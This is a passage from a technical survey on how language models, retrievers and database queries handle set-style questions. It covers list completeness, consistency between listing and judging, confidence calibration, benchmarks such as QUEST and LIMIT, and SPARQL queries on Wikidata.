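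Dumitru and colleagues report that the models tended to name well-known organisations and leave out obscure ones, but they base this on reading examples and give no count. Some of their examples don't fit this pattern. A model asked about the Swedish politician Ulf Kristersson gave two of his six posts and left out prime minister, which he became in 2022. A model asked which teams David Beckham played for between 2000 and 2010 left out Manchester United. The training text may have been too old to include Kristersson's time as prime minister, and the model may have got the period wrong for Manchester United, which Beckham had joined well before 2000.

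GPT-4o mini also made mistakes with dates. Even for the teams and posts it got right, its years matched the reference years only 55 percent on average, measured as the number of years that appear in both answers divided by the number that appear in either. When a question covers only a certain period, these mistakes lead to errors in the list.

Dumitru and colleagues tested such limits by having GPT-4o, a larger model, rewrite some of the questions. One version asks only about a stated period, and the other asks what came before or after a certain post or team. Both require an intersection, for example of the posts a politician held and the posts that began after a certain date. With the right information box in the prompt, GPT-4o mini's F1 was 0.82 on the questions with a stated period and 0.86 on the others, compared with 0.93 when it had to list everything. Because the prompt contained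 the facts, the additional errors probably come from set reasoning, although some may come from faults in the rewritten answers.

In the second version, the model's main problem was including items that didn't belong, with a precision of 0.83 and a completeness of 0.94. In a closed-book example of a similar mistake, the model was asked which positions the Canadian politician Rob Nicholson held after serving as Minister of National Defence, and it included Minister of National Defence in its answer.

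## Do models' yes-or-no answers agree with their lists?

A model may leave *Moon* out of its list of science-fiction films shot in England but answer yes when asked whether *Moon* is one. One of the two answers must be wrong, and we can tell this without looking up where the film was shot. Evaluators can therefore look for such contradictions even when they have no reliable reference set.

### Three conditions

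Let L(A) be the items a model gives when asked for all of set A, and let Y(A) be the items it accepts when asked about them one at a time. B is a second set, and the sign ⊆ means "lies inside". A consistent model meets three conditions:

1. L(A) ⊆ Y(A): it affirms every item that it listed.
2. Y(A) ⊆ L(A): it lists every item that it would affirm.
3. L(A ∩ B) ⊆ L(A) ∩ L(B): every item it gives for "A and B" is also on its list for A and its list for B.

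Omitting *Moon* breaks the second condition. A model breaks the first if it lists *The Matrix* among the films shot in England and then answers no when asked whether it was shot there. It breaks the third if it names *Alien* as a science-fiction film shot in England but leaves it off its list of science-fiction films.

The second condition applies only to requests for a full list. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question that asks for one noble gas. There are seven right answers, but a model will name helium far more often than oganesson. The model doesn't contradict itself if it also answers yes when asked whether oganesson is a noble gas.

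The third condition resembles a rule that Uceda-Sosa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested with questions generated from hierarchies of concepts. For example, whatever is true of all surgeons must also be true of cardiac surgeons. Several leading models of the time broke such rules. Models can even contradict themselves about a single item. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) cites a test in which Llama 2 70B answered "true" when asked whether an albatross is an organism and again when asked whether an albatross is not an organism.

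Comparing answers two at a time can miss a contradiction. Suppose a model says that the film club has two science-fiction films shot in England, then answers yes when asked separately whether *2001*, *Alien* and *Moon* are among them. The four answers can't all be true, although any three of them could be true together.

Song, Son and Lee (2025), in *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks*, tested whether models notice conflicts of this kind. One example states that a train arrives at 8 or 9, that it doesn't arrive at 8, and that it doesn't arrive at 9. GPT-4o did worse than a much smaller network they trained for the task. *Foundations of Global Consistency Checking with Noisy LLM Oracles* (2026) adds that models judge a whole group of claims less reliably as the group grows. For set queries, a short program is a safer way to compare the lists,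 counts and yes-or-no answers.

### Consistent but wrong

If a model's answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but answers that agree can also be wrong. A model that wrongly places *The Matrix* at an English studio may list the film, answer yes when asked about it, and include it in the intersection. Its answers would then meet all three conditions despite being wrong. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021) states that consistent answers need not be correct.

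*Reasoning about concepts with LLMs* (2024) describes asking a model about one fact in several wordings. A mixture of yes and no answers shows that the model is inconsistent, but if it says no every time when the right answer is yes, it may lack the fact.

A model can also meet some of the conditions trivially. An empty list always meets the first condition, and so does any list if the model answers yes to everything. To rule out the second case, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues had a model write one correct and one misleading answer to a question, then showed it both in random order and asked which was right (*Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, 2023).

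On closed-book questions, GPT-4 chose the answer it had earlier given as correct 95.3 percent of the time. It averaged 76 percent across five kinds of task, including arithmetic, where guessing would give about 50 percent. So even in 2023, a leading model rarely contradicted itself about a single fact. But the test covered only one answer per question, so it could not detect a member missing from a list.

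### Producing and judging

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 65B a set of 56 questions such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?" About 17 percent of the people it listed were right. When they asked a separate question about each person, such as where Hillary Clinton was born, about 70 percent of the answers were right.

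These two figures measure different things. Since 83 percent of the people listed did not belong there, a checker that rejected everyone would have been right 83 percent of the time. The 70 percent is informative because the model had to name a birthplace rather than answer yes or no.

Chain-of-Verification uses this difference to correct a list:

1. The model drafts a list.
2. It writes questions that would check the draft.
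3. It answers those questions, in the better versions without seeing the draft.
4. It writes a final list that takes the answers into account.

In the best version, precision on the birthplace questions rose from 0.17 to 0.36. The checks reduced the average number of wrong people per list from 2.95 to 0.68, but they also reduced the number of right ones by about a third, from 0.59 to 0.38. The questions concern only people already in the draft, so they can't reveal anyone it left out.

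Precision also depended on how the checks were done. On 55 questions based on QUEST's categories, it was 0.22 when the model answered each check in a separate prompt and 0.15 when the draft was in the same prompt. With the draft in the prompt, the model tended to repeat its mistakes. When the separate prompts used yes-or-no checks instead, precision was 0.19. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever claim a yes-or-no question contained.

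More recent work suggests why judging is easier. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open-weight models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to judge whether a fact was true before they could produce it. When they were then trained on unrelated facts, they soon lost the ability to produce the old ones but remained better at judging them.

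When the training text changed an answer, the models produced only the new answer but accepted both the old and the new one. A model with this problem could correctly list the current members of a cabinet and still say yes when asked whether a minister who had left was a member.

The gap also appears in stronger models. With little reasoning, GPT-5.4 could give the final score of about half of the basketball games it was asked about from around 2013. It accepted 80 percent of correct scores and rejected 88 percent of false ones. The comparison favors judging scores over recalling them, because a guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question and almost never on a score.

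More reasoning didn't make the models noticeably better at either task, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to say yes to both true and false claims. By contrast, reasoning helped recall on lists and Wikipedia facts. Perhaps a game score has too few associations for reasoning to lead a model to it.

*Knowing Without Naming* (2026) found a similar gap with vocabulary. Models could still recognise most of the words they had failed to produce from a definition, even when the wrong options were close in meaning. Calderon and colleagues compare such cases to a person who has a name on the tip of the tongue.

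A model can also leave out an item because of the order in which it lists the others. Schrader, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *The Canonical Order Problem*, tested 37 sets of known size, such as the planets and the official languages of the EU. Asked for the 16 German states, Gemma 3 12B would most likely list all of them in alphabetical order. But when its answer already began with nine states in random order, it tended to leave out Bremen. It evidently could identify Bremen as a German state, so a yes-or-no question would probably have produced an answer that contradicted the list. Asking for a whole set may therefore be safer than giving the members one already knows and asking for the rest.

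Judging a whole list is a different task from judging its items. *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?* (2025) tested whole-list judgments with logic programs, in which a set of rules determines which facts belong to a solution. Models misjudged 41 percent of the correct solutions and a similar share of solutions with one fact deleted. If this carries over to factual lists, asking a model whether its list is complete is a poor check.

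### How wrong judgments become wrong lists

There are two simple ways to get an intersection from a closed-book model without asking for it directly. One is to ask for both lists and have a program intersect them. As with gaps in a knowledge base, if the model lists 80 percent of each set and its omissions are independent, the result will contain on average 64 percent of the true intersection (0.8 × 0.8).

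The other way is to ask the model to list A and then ask whether each item on the list belongs to B. Suppose A has 100 members, 5 of which are also in B. Suppose also that the model lists 80 percent of A, accepts 95 percent of the items that belong to B, and wrongly accepts 5 percent of those that don't.

| Stage | In B | Not in B |
|---|---|---|
| Members of A | 5 | 95 |
| Listed by the model | 4 | 76 |
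| Accepted as members of B | 3.8 | 3.8 |

On average, the final list has 3.8 right items and 3.8 wrong ones, so its precision is 0.50. Its completeness is 3.8/5, or 0.76. The model judged 95 percent of the items correctly, but half of the list is wrong because the model had many more chances to accept a wrong item than a right one.

More generally, let *c* be the share of A that the model lists, *t* the share of true members of B that it accepts, and *f* the share of non-members that it accepts. Let *p* be the prevalence, the share of A's members that really belong to B. Then, approximately:

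precision = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

completeness = *ct*

If a model again accepts 95 percent of true members and 5 percent of false ones, its precision is 0.95 when half of A belongs to B, 0.50 when 5 percent does, and 0.16 when 1 percent does. Tests of judging often give true and false claims equal weight, as Davidson and colleagues do, so their scores describe the first case, which is the easiest. If GPT-5.4 judged films as it judged basketball scores, accepting 80 percent of true members and 12 percent of false ones, precision in the example would be 0.26 and completeness 0.64.

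Starting from the smaller set therefore helps. If B has only 10 members, 5 of them in A, the model can list B and check whether each item is in A. With the same error rates, it gets 3.8 right items and 0.2 wrong ones, for a precision of 0.95 and the same completeness as before. If a model instead skipped the list and judged all 325,505 entities in QUEST, a false-acceptance rate of 5 percent would lead it to accept about 16,000 wrong items for a query with at most 20 right ones.

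These results all assume that errors are independent, but often they aren't. As with missing records, a model may well omit the same obscure films from both lists. The completeness of the intersection could then be as high as 0.80 instead of 0.64.

Models are also more likely to falsely accept near misses. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 which songs held certain positions on the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly music chart. The models were more likely to accept a wrong song if it had held that position a week earlier or later than if it was a random song from the top ten. A list of A may contain many near misses for B, in which case a false-acceptance rate measured on random items would underestimate the errors on that list.

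Dependence also limits how much repeated checking helps. If we kept only the items that the model accepted twice, and the two checks were independent, the first example would have 3.61 right items and 0.19 wrong ones. Precision would rise from 0.50 to 0.95, and completeness would fall slightly. But if the model has learned a false claim, it will probably give the same wrong answer both times, and the second check will remove almost nothing.

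### Whether confidence can flag an error

If a model were less confident about its wrong items, a program could remove them or send them to a person. One common way to estimate confidence is to ask the same question many times and see how often the model gives the same answer, but this works badly when there are several right answers.

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, use headache drugs to illustrate the problem. Suppose a model answers the same question 20 times and is right 18 times, and its confidence in an answer is the share of times it gives that answer. If acetaminophen is the only right answer, the model's confidence in it is 18/20, or 0.9. If ibuprofen is also right, and the model names acetaminophen 6 times and ibuprofen 12 times, its confidence in acetaminophen drops to 0.3. The model then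 looks unreliable even though it is right just as often.

MACE, a benchmark built to measure the effect, has 12,000 questions with 1, 2, 4 or 6 right answers each. The questions cover subjects such as awards, political offices and rivers, and each asks for only one answer. The table shows the results, in percent, for Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024.

| Right answers available | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
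| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Confidence from repeated answers | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| Confidence the model states | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |
| Probability of "true" when it checks its answer | 79.2 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 75.4 |

When a question had more right answers, the model was right more often, but every measure of its confidence fell. Confidence measured from repeated answers fell almost three times as much for this model as for the 8B version, probably because the larger model knew more of the right answers and alternated among them.

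Confidence scores help find errors if right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. AUROC measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50 percent is no better than chance. Confidence estimated from repeated answers had an AUROC of 80.2 percent on questions with one right answer and 75.3 percent on the full mixture. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of only 55.8 percent on the mixture, so it was almost useless for finding errors.

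Wang and colleagues address this by adding up the probabilities of all the different answers the model gives, which raises AUROC on the mixture to 76.7 percent. In the headache example, acetaminophen and ibuprofen would both count towards the total. But the result is one score for the whole question, so it can't show which item in a list is wrong.

Rodriguez and colleagues offer a method that scores each item separately. A low probability may mean that an item is wrong, or only that people seldom mention it, as with oganesson. To separate the two, they compare how often the model would give an item when asked for a right answer and when asked for a wrong one. For an idealised, consistent speaker, they derive this relationship:

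*V* / (1 − *V*) ≈ *G* / *W*

*V* is the probability that the speaker judges the item correct, *G* is the probability that the speaker produces it when asked for a correct answer, and *W* is the probability that the speaker produces it when asked for an incorrect one. Suppose a model names oganesson once in 1,000 attempts when asked for a noble gas, but once in 100,000 when asked for something that isn't one. The ratio of *G* to *W* is 100 to 1, which is strong evidence that oganesson is a noble gas, even though the model rarely names it.

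The relationship is approximate because it assumes that an item's general frequency affects *G* and *W* equally, which is hard to verify. In a test on ten categories, with equal numbers of members and non-members, the correction still raised Gemma 2 9B's AUROC from 66.9 to 81.2 percent. Training the model to make its two kinds of answer agree raised the AUROC to about 92 percent. These scores come from ranking items that the researchers supplied, so they don't measure whether the model's own lists improved.

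Confidence helps even less with missing members. MACE doesn't test for them, and an item that the model never gives has no score. Asking for the list several times may bring up members that the model sometimes omits. The model can then judge each one separately, though it may wrongly accept some items, as described above. A member that the model never lists has to come from another source, such as a collection of documents.

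## Does document retrieval find every member of a set?

A model that can't recall a film may still recognise it as a correct answer when given the film's page. Retrieval is meant to supply that page. A retriever scores every document in a collection and keeps the top *k*, and a language model then decides which belong in the answer. Any member whose page isn't in the top *k* is left out of the answer.

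Recall@k is the share of the reference set that appears among the top *k* documents. As with counts, a small *k* limits how complete the results can be. If a set has 37 members, *k* is 20 and each document covers one entity, recall@k cannot exceed 20/37, or about 0.54.

Retrievers often miss many members of a set even when they return enough documents to include them all. In QUEST, no set has more than 20 members, so the top 100 documents have room for every member. But the best retriever that Malaviya and colleagues trained in 2023 had a Recall@100 of 0.476. Its top 100 contained the whole set for only 14 percent of queries, and its top 1,000 for 41 percent.

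### Sets from Wikipedia categories

QUEST has 3,357 queries about films, books, plants and animals. Malaviya and colleagues took Wikipedia categories as their basic sets and combined up to three of them using seven templates, such as A ∩ B and A ∩ B ∖ C. For an intersection of two categories, each category had to contain more than 50 entities, and their overlap had to contain 2 to 20. Most entities in each category are therefore near misses that meet only one of the query's two conditions.

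A crowd worker reworded each combination as a natural query, and three others checked the wording, which removed about 11 percent of the queries. For films and books, workers also read the page of each supposed member and rejected about 24 percent of the query-page pairs they checked because the page didn't seem to fit. The final sets have 10.5 members on average. Retrievers search the text of the pages but not the category labels.

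This procedure removed false members but could not add missing ones. Malaviya and colleagues examined items that their best system had returned and that had been counted as wrong, and judged 28.8 percent of them to be correct. Nearly all of these were missing from the Wikipedia categories. By contrast, most of the members that the system had missed did belong, including 91 percent of those in films and books. QUEST's precision scores are therefore too low, but poor completeness is mostly due to real omissions by the system. In *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT*, Scales, Schärli and Bousquet (2025) found both false and missing members in the reference answers to a subset of 100 questions and revised those answers by hand.

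Two other benchmarks from 2022, QAMPARI and RoMQA, also have questions with many answers. The answers to a QAMPARI question are spread over several paragraphs. RoMQA questions combine conditions from Wikidata. A single Wikipedia sentence can confirm each of these conditions, while confirming a QUEST condition may require reading a whole page.

### One vector for several conditions

BM25, a standard method since the 1990s, scores a document by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. Most newer retrievers are "dense", meaning that a neural network turns the query and each document into separate vectors of the same length, each a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. The score is usually their dot product, which multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. This is fast because the network can compute the document vectors in advance, but it means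 those vectors can't depend on the query.

Adding up a page's scores for each condition is a poor way to find pages that meet all of them, because a strong match on one condition can outweigh a weaker match on both. For example, if vectors had only two numbers, one for science fiction and one for England, the query for science-fiction films shot in England would be (1, 1). A page for *The Matrix* at (0.9, 0) would score 0.9. A page for *Moon* that mentions its English studio only briefly might be (0.6, 0.2) and score 0.8. *The Matrix* would then rank higher, although only *Moon* meets both conditions.

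The numbers in real vectors don't have such simple meanings, but the errors look similar. When the 2023 retriever ranked a wrong document above a correct one for an A ∩ B query, the wrong document met one of the two conditions in 64 percent of sampled cases.

"Not" causes a different problem, because a query that excludes Tunisia still mentions it. *LogiCoL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of queries such as "films set in Libya and Tunisia" and "films set in Libya, but not in Tunisia". No film can satisfy both, but with a conventionally trained retriever, the document scores for the two kinds of query had a correlation of 0.88, and their top 100 results shared many documents.

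### How many sets can a vector tell apart?

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove that vectors of a fixed length can't represent every possible set. Suppose a collection has *n* documents, and we want every group of *k* documents to be the top *k* for some query. All vectors have length 1, and each member must outscore each non-member by at least 2γ. If C(*n*, *k*) is the number of different groups, then the number of dimensions, *d*, must satisfy:

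*d* ≥ log C(*n*, *k*) / log(1 + 1/γ)

The proof is a packing argument. Any two groups differ, so their queries must rank some pair of documents in opposite orders. With the required gap in scores, the two query vectors must be at least 2γ apart. If we draw a ball of radius γ around each query vector, the balls don't overlap, and they all fit inside a larger ball of radius 1 + γ. That ball has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^*d* of them. If there are more groups than that, the vectors need more dimensions.

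With a score gap of 0.2 and a million documents, vectors need at least 425 dimensions for sets of 100 and at least 3,296 for sets of 1,000. The largest vectors in research have around 4,096 dimensions, and web search often uses fewer than 1,000. Without the required gap, about 2*k* dimensions would be enough for sets of *k* documents, regardless of the total number of documents, but the vectors would need unlimited precision.

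The theorem doesn't explain the poor scores on QUEST. For sets of 20 from a collection of that size, the formula gives a minimum of only 89 dimensions. Practical models may need several times the minimum, but many already have that many dimensions. We also can't use the theorem to predict which sets a given model will fail on, or whether anyone would ask for them.

Weller and colleagues built a benchmark, LIMIT, to test whether such failures appear in simple text. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things an invented person likes, and 1,000 queries of the form "Who likes X?" Each query has two right answers, both from the same group of 46 people. The queries cover almost every possible pair in that group, so a retriever must be able to put nearly any two of their documents at the top of its results.

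No single-vector model reached a Recall@100 of 20 percent. Even when the collection contained only those 46 people, the best model's top two results included just 54 percent of the right answers. But when Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly to fit this small test, 12 dimensions were enough. The models had 1,024 or more, so the theoretical limit didn't cause these failures. The models seem to use their dimensions poorly for this kind of text. Even after training on similar queries, another off-the-shelf model reached a Recall@100 of only 11 percent on the full collection.

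### Thirteen retrievers on four benchmarks

*Reproducing Complex Set-Compositional Information Retrieval* (Degenhart, Timman et al., SIGIR 2026) tests 13 retrieval systems under the same setup on QUEST, LIMIT and a larger version of QUEST that joins the same conditions with different operators. It also introduces LIMIT+, which applies QUEST's seven templates to LIMIT's people, as in "Who likes Thin Mints but not the Los Angeles Rams?" LIMIT+ has 700 queries, and the average reference set has 37 members. A program computes each set from the lists of likes, so no member can be missing.

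The table gives Recall@100.

| System | Type | QUEST | QUEST+Variants | LIMIT | LIMIT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Word matching | 0.197 | 0.093 | 0.964 | 0.837 |
| Contriever | One vector | 0.146 | 0.073 | 0.146 | 0.112 |
| Promptriever | One vector | 0.092 | 0.053 | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Qwen3-Embedding | One vector | 0.384 | 0.196 | 0.051 | 0.045 |
| E5-Mistral | One vector | 0.336 | 0.170 | 0.060 | 0.068 |
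| E5-base | One vector | 0.318 | 0.158 | 0.038 | 0.032 |
| GritLM-7B | One vector | 0.419 | 0.211 | 0.097 | 0.094 |
| ReasonIR | One vector, trained on reasoning queries | 0.364 | 0.192 | 0.089 | 0.130 |
| LogiCoL | One vector, trained on set operations | 0.419 | 0.217 | 0.015 | 0.017 |
| ModernColBERT | One vector per token | 0.294 | 0.150 | 0.930 | 0.733 |
| SPLADE | Learned word weights | 0.393 | 0.186 | 0.810 | 0.614 |
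| Set-Comp | SPLADE with vector arithmetic | 0.289 | 0.180 | 0.810 | 0.368 |
| Search-R1 | Model that rewrites BM25 searches | 0.228 | 0.110 | 0.960 | 0.829 |

On QUEST, the best systems found about 42 percent of the members, twice as many as BM25. The order was almost reversed on the synthetic benchmarks, where BM25 found 96 percent of the members for single-condition queries and 84 percent for composed queries, while LogiCoL, which tied for first place on QUEST, found less than 2 percent. SPLADE was the only system to do fairly well on both QUEST and the synthetic benchmarks. ReasonIR, which is trained for reasoning, scored no better than ordinary models of its size. Search-R1, which searches repeatedly, added only three points to BM25's score on QUEST.

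Most of the QUEST scores closely match earlier reports, but ModernColBERT's 0.930 on LIMIT is far above the 0.548 that Weller and colleagues found, so it should be treated with caution. The comparison also leaves out the retriever from 2023, which scored 0.476 on QUEST, higher than any QUEST score in the table.

### Results by operation and depth

Intersection ("and") is the hardest operation on QUEST. In 2023, the best complete system had an F1 of 0.28 on unions of two sets, 0.27 on single conditions, 0.19 on differences and 0.09 on intersections. Degenhart and colleagues found a similar pattern using nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that gives more credit for correct items ranked near the top. Over the top 20 results, LogiCoL scored 0.39 on single conditions, 0.17 on differences and 0.12 on intersections of two sets.

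Every added condition also made the task harder. GritLM's nDCG on QUEST fell from about 0.35 with one condition to about 0.13 with three. On LIMIT+, BM25's scores declined gradually, while LogiCoL and the general single-vector models scored close to zero with two or three conditions.

Recall differs between set operations partly because the sets differ in size. In LIMIT+, the average set has one member for A ∖ B queries and 128 for A ∩ B ∖ C. On the larger version of QUEST, the trained retrievers that Shen and colleagues tested had their lowest Recall@100 on unions, although unions are easy on QUEST itself. The top-*k* ceiling probably explains the low recall, because a union can have far more than 100 members.

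### What the synthetic test proves

Degenhart and colleagues conclude that much of the progress on QUEST comes from learned associations between topics, not from applying the query's conditions. For instance, a retriever may rank a page about orchids and Borneo highly for a query about Malaysian plants because it has learned that these topics are related. LIMIT+ removes such clues, because a person's taste in biscuits doesn't predict their taste in football teams.

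The single-vector models already failed on LIMIT, where each query has one condition, so we can't attribute their failure on LIMIT+ to the "and" and "not" operators it adds. The more direct conclusion is that these models can't pick out one detail from a list of unrelated ones.

BM25's high score doesn't show that it applies the operators either. The queries use the same words as the documents, which is ideal for word matching. BM25 also ignores the meaning of "not", so for the query about Thin Mints and the Rams, it raises the scores of people who like the Rams, even though the query excludes them. The right people can still appear in its top 100, and Recall@100 doesn't penalise the wrong people who appear there too.

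Weller and colleagues tested the effect of wording by replacing the items in the 46-person collection with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". BM25's score dropped by more than 89 percent, putting it below most of the single-vector models, while Qwen3-Embedding's dropped by 39 percent. People rarely know the exact words of the pages they are looking for, so QUEST is probably closer to ordinary searches. LIMIT+ is more like searching for exact names or product codes.

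### When every member is among the candidates

To test judging separately from searching, Degenhart and colleagues gave several models a short list of candidate documents for each query. The list contained every correct document and ten wrong ones, five that BM25 had ranked highly and five that it had ranked at the bottom. The models scored the documents, and the table gives nDCG over the top five.

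| Model | QUEST | LIMIT+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Oss-120B | 0.889 | 0.970 |
| OrLog | 0.870 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.751 | 0.858 |
| MonoT5 | 0.155 | 0.033 |

The language models usually put correct documents first, which suggests that finding the candidates is the harder step. Weller and colleagues saw the same contrast on LIMIT, where Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly with all 46 documents in its prompt.

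However, the test is easier than a real search because the candidates include only ten wrong documents. About half of the candidates for a typical QUEST query are correct, so even a random order should score roughly 0.5. MonoT5, an older model for ranking passages, scored much lower, possibly because of a fault in the setup, such as reversed scores. Even a good ranking doesn't show how many of the top documents belong to the set.

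OrLog (Hoveyda, Piepenbrock and colleagues, 2026), the second system in the table, has a language model judge each condition separately. A program then combines the judgments using the rules of probability. If the model gives a film a 0.9 probability of being science fiction and a 0.8 probability of being shot in England, the film scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for meeting both conditions and 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98 for meeting at least one.

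The method was tested on the top 20 documents that the E5-base retriever returned for each QUEST query. It raised the share of queries with a correct entity in first place from 18 to 31 percent, compared with 26 percent when a language model judged the whole query at once. Reordering these documents could not have raised the share above 57 percent, because the top 20 contained a correct entity for only 981 of the 1,727 queries.

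OrLog's largest gains were on "or" queries, and it hardly helped with "and" queries. Models that judged the whole query tended to reject an entity that met only one of two alternatives, as if "or" meant "and", which is the opposite of the retrievers' error. OrLog also needs the documents. When the model judged from the entity's name alone, the share of queries with a correct entity in first place fell to 16 percent, lower than in the original ranking.

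Scales and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro give evidence and reasons for each of the top 40 candidates and then check each one again. Combined with retrieval, this raised F1 by 0.16 over the previous best result on their revised questions and did better than putting the whole collection in the prompt. But that collection had only 328 entities, so the top 40 covered about an eighth of it.

### Training a retriever on set operations

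Some researchers have tried to build set operations into the retriever. LogiCoL trains the retriever on groups of queries that share conditions but differ in their operators, and adds two penalties to ordinary training. One applies when the retriever scores documents too similarly for two queries that can't share answers, such as "orchids of Malaysia but not Thailand" and "orchids of Thailand". The other applies when a document scores well for "A and B" but badly for "A".

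With LogiCoL, the correlation between "A and B" and "A not B" queries fell from 0.88 to 0.13, but completeness improved much less. For E5-base, Recall@100 on QUEST was 31.0 percent before any training, 40.0 percent after ordinary training on QUEST and 42.1 percent with LogiCoL. The share of queries with a correct entity in first place was two points lower with LogiCoL than with ordinary training.

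Even these gains may come partly from retrievers memorizing the answers to training queries. *Constructing Set-Compositional and Negated Representations for First-Stage Ranking* reports that QUEST's training and test queries overlap. For example, the training query "Books about monarchs but not about France" shares 75 percent of its answers with a test query that excludes Napoleon instead.

### Adding and subtracting word weights

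The same paper introduces the vector arithmetic behind Set-Comp. It uses SPLADE, which represents a text as weights on ordinary words, including related words that the text doesn't contain. This makes "not" easier to express. For a query about books on monarchs but not European monarchs, plain SPLADE gives "european" a weight of +1.02, which favors the books that should be excluded. Subtracting the whole negative part would fix that but would also weaken "monarch". The method instead subtracts only words that are absent from the positive part, so "european" gets −1.17 and "monarch" keeps its full weight.

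For queries joined by "and", the method scores pairs of words, so a document gets credit for containing both "education" and "disability". Training used films and books, so the tests used only plants and animals to avoid overlap between training and test data.

| Query | Method | Recall@100 |
|---|---|---|
| A not B | Plain SPLADE | 0.307 |
| A not B | Drop "not B" and search for A | 0.390 |
| A not B | Subtract the words specific to B | 0.398 |
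| A and B | Plain SPLADE | 0.209 |
| A and B | Score pairs of words | 0.268 |

Ignoring "not" and everything after it worked almost as well as the subtraction. Wrong results don't lower completeness, so this shortcut can still score well. If we ask for the film club's science-fiction films not shot in England and get all four of its science-fiction films, completeness is 1.00, although three of the four are wrong. Subtraction had a clearer advantage near the top of the ranking.

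In tests by Degenhart and colleagues, the arithmetic nearly doubled SPLADE's nDCG on QUEST's A ∖ B queries, from 0.10 to 0.19, but lowered its Recall@100 over all QUEST queries from 0.393 to 0.289. The method also needs queries that are already divided into A and B. The researchers used QUEST's divisions, though they found that language models could divide the queries accurately.

### Splitting the query into conditions

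A simpler method is to search for each condition separately and combine the scores. *When Should Queries Be Decomposed?* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on queries with up to ten conditions. For queries with four or more, splitting made the search worse, lowering nDCG by 1.6 to 4.3 points out of 100. Splitting helped when a second model then rescored the top 50 documents, raising nDCG by 3.9 to 7.6 points over rescoring with the full query.

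Searching for each condition separately can miss members of the set because a single condition can match too many documents. "Shot in England" fits thousands of films, so an obscure science fiction film shot there may rank too low to count as a match. Searching with the full query at least favours pages that mention both conditions. Once the list of candidates is short, checking each condition separately no longer carries this risk, and it shows which condition a document fails.

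In a search test on a sample of the queries, splitting each query into single conditions lowered average nDCG from 72.7 to 58.7, while splitting it into pieces with two or three conditions lowered it only to 71.6. Each query in this benchmark has only one document that meets every condition, so these results may not hold for finding complete sets.

### Keeping more documents

Since language models judge candidates fairly well, a retriever could simply pass on more of them. With LogiCoL, going from the top 100 to the top 1,000 raises the share of QUEST members found from 42 to 74 percent. The cost is a much lower prevalence. Suppose a set has ten members, and the judging model accepts 95 percent of true members and 5 percent of everything else:

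| Documents kept | Members among them | Right items accepted | Wrong items accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 49.6 | 0.12 |

To keep precision at 0.45 with 1,000 documents, the model would have to wrongly accept fewer than 1 percent of the non-members. The answer would still omit three of the ten members.

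## Do database queries and code make answers exact?

A retriever ranks documents, and someone has to decide where to cut off the ranking, whereas a database query returns exactly the records that meet its conditions. If a language model can translate a question into the right query, the database will intersect and count the records without mistakes.

### One question from start to finish

Suppose we want to know how many people affiliated with the University of Washington School of Music also studied at the university. Liu, Semnani and colleagues (2024), in *SPINACH*, use a longer version of this question to show how their agent writes queries for Wikidata. For the short version, a correct query looks like this:

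```
SELECT (COUNT(DISTINCT ?person) AS ?number) WHERE {
  ?person wdt:P1416 wd:Q98035717 .   # affiliation: School of Music
  ?person wdt:P69   wd:Q219563 .     # educated at: the university
}
```

Wikidata gives every entity a Q number and every property a P number. The shared variable, here `?person`, makes the result an intersection, as in the Robert Pattinson query. `COUNT(DISTINCT ?person)` counts each person once.

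| Step | In this question | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the entities | The School of Music and the university | Model, with a search tool |
| Choose the properties | "Affiliation" and "educated at" | Model |
| Write the query | Two conditions on one person, then a count | Model |
| Run the query | Match, intersect, remove duplicates, count | Database |
| Inspect and revise | Does the number look plausible? | Model |

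Only the database's step is exact. If the model chose "employer" instead of "affiliation", the database would return an exact count of a different group of people.

The original question also asks which instruments these people play, so the query needs a third line. Someone who plays both the piano and the organ then appears in two rows, and a plain COUNT would count that person twice. DISTINCT prevents this. The new line also removes everyone whose instrument Wikidata doesn't record, and DISTINCT doesn't restore them. The model has to mark the instrument as OPTIONAL to keep them.

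The agent took 13 actions to answer the full question. It looked up some identifiers and wrote a complete query, which failed because the model had made up one of the Q numbers. It then ran simpler queries, read an entity's Wikidata page, found the mistake and corrected it.

After each query, the agent receives rows, an empty table, a syntax error or a timeout notice. A syntax error means the query has to change, and an empty table is a reason to suspect a problem. But rows from a query that doesn't quite match the question look just like a correct result. The agent also sees only the first and last five rows of a long table, so it could easily overlook a problem in the middle.

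### Writing the whole query at once

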